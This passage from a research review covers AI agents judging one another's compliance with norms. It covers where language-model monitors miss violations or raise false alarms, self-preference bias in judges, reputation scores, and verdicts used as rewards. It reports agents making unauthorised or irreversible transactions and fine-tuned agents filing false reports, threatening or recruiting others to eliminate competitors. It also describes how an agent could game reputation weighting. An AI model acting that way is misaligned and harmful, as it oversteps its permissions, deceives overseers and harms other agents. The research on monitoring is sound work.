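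The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of the 27 violations, even though it received the full conversation, every tool call and the grading program's source code. When Ye and colleagues added the services' own logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Two people reviewed the 12 cases blind, and the final human verdict agreed with the program each time. The agents had, for instance, taken irreversible steps before getting confirmation or made transactions that nobody had authorised. According to Ye and colleagues, the judge could read a rule but not reliably check it against the record, and it sometimes rationalised the agent's actions.

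The 44% miss rate is a rough estimate because the 12 missed violations came from only six task families. Gemini 3 Flash is also a lighter model than Gemini 3 Pro, which did best in CompliBench.

### Too many alarms

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found the opposite problem. They trained one language model, the auditor, to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking its 20 policies. Programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language model judge helped to check the other four. Afterwards, two of the authors labelled 208 instances of those four policies by hand and disagreed on only one. On the remaining 207, the judge compared with them as follows:

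| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

Its recall was 90%, but its precision was only 24%, because it also reported 73% of the conforming instances. Precision varied widely between policies:

| Policy | Precision |
|---|---|
| Mention premium options when available | 65% |
| Do not reveal internal pricing codes | 18% |
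| Suggest a return flight where plausible | 12% |
| Get confirmation before changing anything | 0% |

The last policy requires the assistant to ask the customer to confirm before it books, holds, cancels or modifies a flight. The assistant rarely did any of these things, so it rarely needed confirmation. The judge seems to have reported missing confirmations before the assistant had to ask for them.

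Repeating the check would not have exposed the problem, because the judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time when Mishra and colleagues reran it. Training also made the errors more frequent, because it rewarded the auditor for violations the judge reported. In one training run, the number of reported changes without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a program that checked the actual bookings verified none of them.

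### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The difference is partly due to how researchers collected the cases. CompliBench keeps violations that a language model has already overlooked, so it favours cases that judges miss. The auditor in PROBE learned to produce conversations that the judge would report, which favours false alarms. Neither error rate would apply to an unselected sample of an agent's work.

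The norms differ too. Three of the four policies in PROBE require the assistant to do something in certain circumstances, so a judge that ignores the circumstances will find an omission in almost every reply. The rules in Claw-Eval forbid an action unless a condition holds. If the judge ignores the condition, the forbidden action looks like an ordinary step towards finishing the task. Both errors can therefore result from failing to establish whether a norm applies. This would fit GPT-5's most common error in CompliBench, which was to match a turn to the wrong guideline.

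The available answers can also affect the balance. The judge in PROBE had to choose between "violation" and "no violation", so it had to guess when the evidence was unclear. But offering a third answer does not ensure the judge will use it well. In the household study, even the human annotators never chose "not enough information", although the stories left out details such as the layout of the house.

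### When deterministic checks do better

Claw-Eval's program outperformed the judge because the program's rules concern recorded facts, such as who received an email or whether a tool call deleted a file. For such rules, a *deterministic check*, which always gives the same result for the same record, is cheaper and more reliable. Mohammadi also tested an eight-rule program, which caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

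The program missed every fault of the other two types, invented statements and repeated order lookups, because none of its rules covered them. It did not read the text of replies, so it could not detect invented statements. A ninth rule, which fixed the order in which the agent had to use its tools, caught all 50 repeated lookups. But the rule was too rigid and also raised false alarms, flagging 27 of the 47 Qwen2.5 runs that the program had previously accepted.

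Designers can sometimes change how agents work so that a program can check compliance. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that enforces only policies with objective criteria. In one benchmark, agents normally ask for the user's permission in conversation, where a program cannot easily tell whether it was given. The researchers added a tool through which the agent requests permission and receives it as structured data. If the office recorded clearance in the same way, a program could check the sending ban without a language model. A language model judge would still be useful for norms about tone or misleading statements, which are hard to express as rules.

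### Whether models favour their own kind

If both agents run on the same model, the judging agent might treat the other's behaviour more leniently. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on requirements that a program can verify. For each judge, they compared how often it wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models:

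ratio = share of own failures passed / share of unrelated models' failures passed.

A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with itself. For simple writing instructions, such as "no commas", the ratio exceeded 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The effect was larger for code, where the ratio was 1.7 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

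A model that misunderstood a programming task when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it checks the code, so a high ratio need not mean that the model recognised and favoured its own work. Repeated misunderstanding would matter just as much to an office as favouritism, because two agents with the same misunderstanding will not catch each other's mistakes. Taking a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

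Other recent evidence on self-preference is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own model family, after allowing for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own family when assessing how agents handled complaints, GPT-5 the least. But when Ye and colleagues replaced a Claude judge with one from another company, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over two rival models did not shrink. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a stricter statistical test that only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference passed. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own outputs and nine favoured those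 of others.

How an action is presented to a language model may affect the model's judgment more than who produced the action. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models assessed code and tool use for errors and risks. They failed to report a bad action more often when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. A judging agent should therefore receive another agent's behaviour as outside material in a new conversation.

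A separate judge also has practical advantages over an agent that judges its own actions. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a leading model that knew the policy still carried out forbidden actions in 13–15% of the episodes designed to provoke them and refused about 9% of harmless requests. A separate model, trained on confirmed violations and compliant actions, reduced the forbidden actions by 40–44% and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison does not show how much of this improvement came from using a separate model and how much from training it.

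### What carries over to newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and error rates can change quickly. In CompliBench, GPT-4o caught just over half of the violations, while Gemini 3 Pro caught more than nine in ten. But neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged compliant turns more accurately than GPT-5, so catching more violations did not mean clearing more compliant turns.

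In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (late 2026), two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, recognised every clear-cut violation they reviewed, such as an agent releasing a file that was under a legal hold. These cases show high recall when the rule and the facts are plain, but they do not measure false alarms.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges look for mistakes in 60 failed and 10 successful runs by a small agent. Finding mistakes is a different task from finding norm violations, but it requires reading the record in a similar way.

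| Judge | Failed runs with no mistake reported | Successful runs with a mistake reported |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Two GPT-6 models, each | 1 of 60 | 10 of 10 |

The GPT-6 models rarely overlooked a failure, but they reported a mistake in every successful run. Some of these reports may have been correct, because an agent can make a mistake and still succeed, and ten runs are a small sample. Anyone who replaces an older judge with a newer one should still test the new one on conforming records, because higher recall may come with more false alarms.

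Some results do not depend on which model is the judge. A judge that reads only the final reply receives the same text whether or not the agent skipped the eligibility check, so its expected Δ for that fault is zero, no matter how capable it is.

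## What happens when agents act on their verdicts about one another?

A judging agent can use a verdict privately to decide which agents to work with. It can also use the verdict to train the other agent, or report a violation to a system that punishes violators. The more a verdict can harm the judged agent, the more that agent's competitors stand to gain from a false verdict against it.

### Images and trust

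Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, extend the judgement model of Cointe and colleagues so that an agent remembers its verdicts. It combines them into an *image*, which is a belief about how well another agent behaves. The image starts as a ratio:

image = total weight of conforming actions / total weight of all judged actions.

The judging agent sets the weights, for instance by how recent an action was or how serious its consequences were, and then turns the ratio into a label. In the project's test, a ratio below 0.4 was "improper", 0.4 up to 0.6 was "neutral", and anything higher was "congruent". If the label reaches a chosen threshold, the judging agent trusts the other agent, and its own rules can refer to that trust. For example, one rule might be that delegating a task to an agent known for unethical behaviour is irresponsible. Images can also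 cover only some of the rules, so an office agent might trust a colleague to log its messages but not to keep documents inside the firm.

An agent's image can depend as much on how its actions are weighted as on the actions themselves. Suppose an agent commits five violations and then conforms five times. With equal weights, its image is 0.5. If each action counts half as much as the one after it, the image is 0.97. Boissier and colleagues describe giving recent actions more weight as a form of forgiveness. But an agent that knows about the weighting can repair its image by conforming a few times just before it needs a favour. The ratio also ignores the amount of evidence, since one conforming action out of one gives the same image as a hundred out of a hundred.

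Two judges can form very different images of an agent from the same record. In the project's Robin Hood example, Little John's rules forbid stealing from the poor, while Friar Tuck's forbid stealing from anyone. Suppose both watch an outlaw steal from the rich eight times and give to the poor twice. If every action that breaks no rule counts as conforming, Little John's image of the outlaw is 10/10 and Friar Tuck's is 2/10, so Little John will cooperate with the outlaw and Friar Tuck will not.

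This becomes a problem when agents share their images. If Friar Tuck tells a newcomer only that the outlaw scores 0.2, the newcomer adopts Friar Tuck's norms without knowing what they are. An agent that passes on an image should therefore also pass on the norms it is based on.

Boissier and colleagues tested the model on a simulated market where agents traded shares. Three groups of traders had different moral rules, and other traders placed random orders to keep the market active. One agent judged everybody's trades by its own rules, which concerned matters such as a company's environmental record. Traders with the same ethics as the judge kept similar images, and the images of most others slowly settled at levels that reflected their behaviour. But some of the random traders had images of exactly 0 or 1 because they were assigned particular shares and had to trade only those. Their good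 records were little evidence of commitment, as with any conforming act that an agent cannot avoid.

### Verdicts as a training signal

A judging agent can also use its verdicts to change how other agents behave, as the penalties in Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments did. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) uses a group of judging agents this way in a simulated energy grid. Each judge represents one moral value and applies logical rules to the learning agents' actions. The judges' verdicts determine the learning agents' rewards.

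Chaput's thesis chapter, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, describes the method in detail. The learning agents control the energy use of buildings. The smaller version has 20 households, five offices and a school. The four judges represent security of supply, affordability, environmental sustainability and inclusiveness, which here means similar levels of comfort for everyone.

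An action has several parts, such as how much energy to store and how much to buy. Each judge labels each part moral, immoral or neutral. For example, the sustainability judge could label a purchase from the national grid moral up to a limit of 100 W and immoral above it. The judge's score for the whole action is then

score = moral labels / (moral labels + immoral labels),

or 0.5 if every label is neutral. The learning agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores. Suppose an action has three parts. If one judge labels them moral, neutral and neutral, its score is 1. If another labels them immoral, immoral and moral, its score is 1/3. With only these two judges, the reward is 2/3.

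This number leaves out much of what the judges found. The learning agent cannot tell from 2/3 that one judge objected to two parts of its action, or which parts they were. Rules with thresholds also hide progress. If a rule approves of consumption up to 10% above average, an agent that cuts its consumption from 20% to 12% above average earns nothing for the improvement.

Another drawback of averaging is that an agent can make up for neglecting one value by doing well on another. Chaput also tried using the lowest of the judges' scores as the reward, which forces the agent to work on its weakest value. But if one judge's rules are impossible to satisfy, its low score hides any progress on the other values.

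The learning agents mostly came to satisfy the judges. When only one judge was active, the agents' average reward at the end was close to 1 for affordability and for security of supply, but about 0.5 for inclusiveness. That last score is hard to interpret, because an agent whose actions were all neutral would also get 0.5. A second version, in which the judges weighed arguments for and against each action, produced rewards above 0.9 in every scenario. Chaput and colleagues also found that the agents adapted when the rules changed during training.

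The judges supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so a high score does not rule out flaws in their rules. Chaput gives the example of an agent that hoards energy at one step to earn praise for giving it away at the next. A designer who notices this can add an argument that cancels the credit for giving if the agent has just hoarded.

### When competitors can report one another

The judges in the energy grid gain nothing from their verdicts. Ye and Steinhardt studied agents that do, because they compete with the agents they report. An agent that the system removes earns no further rewards, which can leave more for the others. They ran simulations of up to 15 rounds in three environments:

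- *Marketing.* Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products on a social media platform, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favourite post. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid deceptive claims, for example.
- *Chatbots.* Between 16 and 64 agents compete in pairs. Both members of a pair answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and include accuracy and a ban on helping with harmful activities.
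- *Fishing.* Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The fish reproduce, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 remain. The norms come from a United Nations code and require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

Half the agents in each simulation were meant to be good and half to be bad. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on bad advice and insecure code. They fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code. Neither set of training data involved the three environments or reporting. In three other versions, they used prompts instead. One told the bad agents to win at all costs, another added a hint that the enforcement system could help them eliminate competitors, and a third told them outright to report competitors to eliminate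 them.

A language model judge, GPT-5 mini, provided the ground truth labels by reviewing each agent's actions and written reasoning. An agent with a clear violation in any round counted as a violator for the whole simulation, so even an agent from the good half could be labeled a violator. To test these labels, Ye and Steinhardt compared them with labels from a system that used the more expensive GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment. GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the GPT-5.4 system found.

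The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, it removed conforming agents almost as fast as violators when the bad agents were fine-tuned, because those agents filed many false reports. Some explained why in their written reasoning. One marketing agent reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also sent private messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report someone. A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern of false reports after the same fine-tuning.

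In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and the mechanism worked better. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, conforming or not, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that take too many fish, which are also the ones violating the norms. Prompted bad agents, however, filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were removed within three rounds, even when the prompt told them only to win at all costs.

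A report counted as false if the judge, GPT-5 mini, had not flagged its target. In the comparison, the more expensive judge found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in fishing, so some of the "false" reports were probably correct. GPT-5 mini's errors are unlikely to explain the gap between good and bad agents, because it labelled the targets of both, and only the bad agents wrote about using reports to get rid of competitors.

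### Scores for reliable reporting

An obvious improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt did this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it the norms, the reported agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason, but not the reported agent's private reasoning. The system removed the reported agent only if the model found a clear violation. But a false reporter faced no penalty when the model rejected its report, so it could try again in the next round. Another mechanism, called Backfire, removed the reporter whenever the model rejected a report, so one honest mistake brought the same punishment as a deliberate series of false reports.

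The remaining two mechanisms keep a reliability score for every agent, based on its whole record of reports. If the checking model has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the basic score is

*r* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent that has not reported anyone starts at 2/3. The system uses the scores as follows:

1. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total.
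2. When the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the target. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger this, but an agent with a lower score needs support from further reports.
3. If the model finds a clear violation, the system removes the target.
4. Whatever the result, the system updates the scores of all the agents whose reports contributed to the total, and resets the total to zero.

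An agent can exploit the basic score by mixing true and false reports. One rejected report lowers a new agent's score to 1/2, but two confirmed reports bring it back to 2/3. The agent can therefore make a third of its reports false without losing influence. To prevent this, the second mechanism uses escalating penalties. An agent's first rejected report counts as three, its second as six, its third as nine, and so on:

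*r* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The table shows what happens to an agent whose first reports are all rejected, and how many confirmed reports it would then need to return to 2/3.

| Rejected reports | Basic score | Confirmed reports to recover | Escalating score | Confirmed reports to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

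If the checking model makes no mistakes, an agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above throughout with up to 100 false reports under the basic formula, but only 9 under the escalating one.

These penalties affect only an agent's influence as a reporter. The system never removes an agent for a false report, and it removes violators only after others report them. An agent that files only false reports can therefore stay to the end if it commits no other violation.

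### How well the mechanisms worked

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of conforming agents that each one had removed over successive rounds. They summarised the relation between the two shares in a single number, where 1 means the mechanism did no better than random removal and higher is better. The first three columns of the table cover fine-tuned bad agents, and the last covers chatbot agents explicitly told to misuse reports.

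| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

No mechanism came first in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Backfire came first in five, escalating penalties in four, checking every report in two and the basic score in one. Backfire did best when bad agents filed false reports so freely that they got themselves removed, but it did worse than random removal against the fine-tuned chatbot agents. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, which makes them the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agent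 to expect. In eight of the 12, they also needed less computation for checks than checking every report did.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt reran the mechanism with escalating penalties in a separate test of penalty sizes, using four random seeds instead of eight, its result for fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The measure is also a poor guide to how many violators a mechanism removed, because a mechanism that removes only a few agents scores well if nearly all of them are violators. In some settings, escalating penalties removed violators more slowly than other mechanisms did.

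### What a report reveals about the reporter

Once someone has checked an agent's report about another agent, the result is also evidence about the reporter. Suppose honest agents' reports are correct 90% of the time and opportunists' 40% of the time. If the check is perfect, one rejected report multiplies the odds that the reporter is an opportunist by 6, because opportunists' reports are wrong six times as often. A confirmed report divides those odds by only 2.25.

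Accurate reports are weaker evidence about the agent that files them, because opportunists also file them when they benefit from doing so. In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly real violators, so a judging agent that knew only this would have judged them favorably. It would have learned more from the marketing environment, where agents could benefit from false reports.

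Language model judges also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose the checking model confirms 80% of correct reports and 10% of false ones. It will reject 27% of the honest agents' reports and 62% of the opportunists', so a rejection multiplies the odds that the reporter is an opportunist by only 2.3. Under Backfire, an honest agent willing to file five reports would have a 79% chance of being removed for one of them.

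Escalating penalties are gentler, but over a long period they also lower honest reporters' scores. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if a constant share of an agent's reports is rejected, however small, the agent's score eventually falls towards zero. They present this as a strength, because an abuser can't protect itself by mixing true and false reports in any fixed proportion. But the same happens to an honest agent that is occasionally wrong, or whose correct reports the checking model sometimes rejects. If the model rejects 5% of an agent's reports, the agent's score is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show much of this decline.

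One remedy would be to give old reports less weight, as a forgiving agent does when it forms an image. That would let honest reporters recover, but abusers could also recover by waiting.

An agent can also keep its score at 2/3 by never reporting anyone, which gives a cautious agent a reason to ignore violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could give small bonuses for accurate reports or require agents to review one another from time to time. They also suggest considering whether the reporter and its target compete directly, since a report against a competitor is more likely to be self-serving.

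### Warnings on Moltbook

Agents outside the laboratory also respond to one another's behaviour. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people can deploy personal agents to post and comment on their behalf. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined whether agents there challenge risky instructions when no central moderator does. They analysed a public archive of the site with 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents.

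The study used keywords to identify both instructions and responses. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one cue such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. A comment counted as "norm enforcement" if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". The other comment categories were endorsement, toxicity and everything else.

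Most comments fell into the last category, and endorsements were more common than warnings. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. Toxic comments were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang call the increase in warnings significant but do not describe a statistical test.

They interpret the pattern as "selective social regulation", but their measures support a weaker conclusion. "We should be kind to new members" would count as an action-inducing post, and "this isn't risky at all" would count as norm enforcement. The pattern can also arise without any judgement of the poster, because posts with instructions are probably more often about software, and discussions of software often mention what is unsafe.

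Even a genuine warning does not show that the agent holds a norm. An agent that writes "don't run this, it will delete your files" may only be predicting a bad outcome. Language models also learn to add safety warnings during training, and an agent's owner may have told it to be careful. If many agents run on similar models, they could all give the same warning without having developed a shared norm on Moltbook.

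Anagnou and Salge count a behaviour as a norm if the group's reactions sustain it. To apply that test here, researchers would need to know whether posters changed their behaviour after a warning, or whether other agents avoided those who ignored one. Manik and Wang measured neither and could not tell whether any agent had followed the instructions. There were also few responses to study. The archive had 5,712 comments and 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comment.
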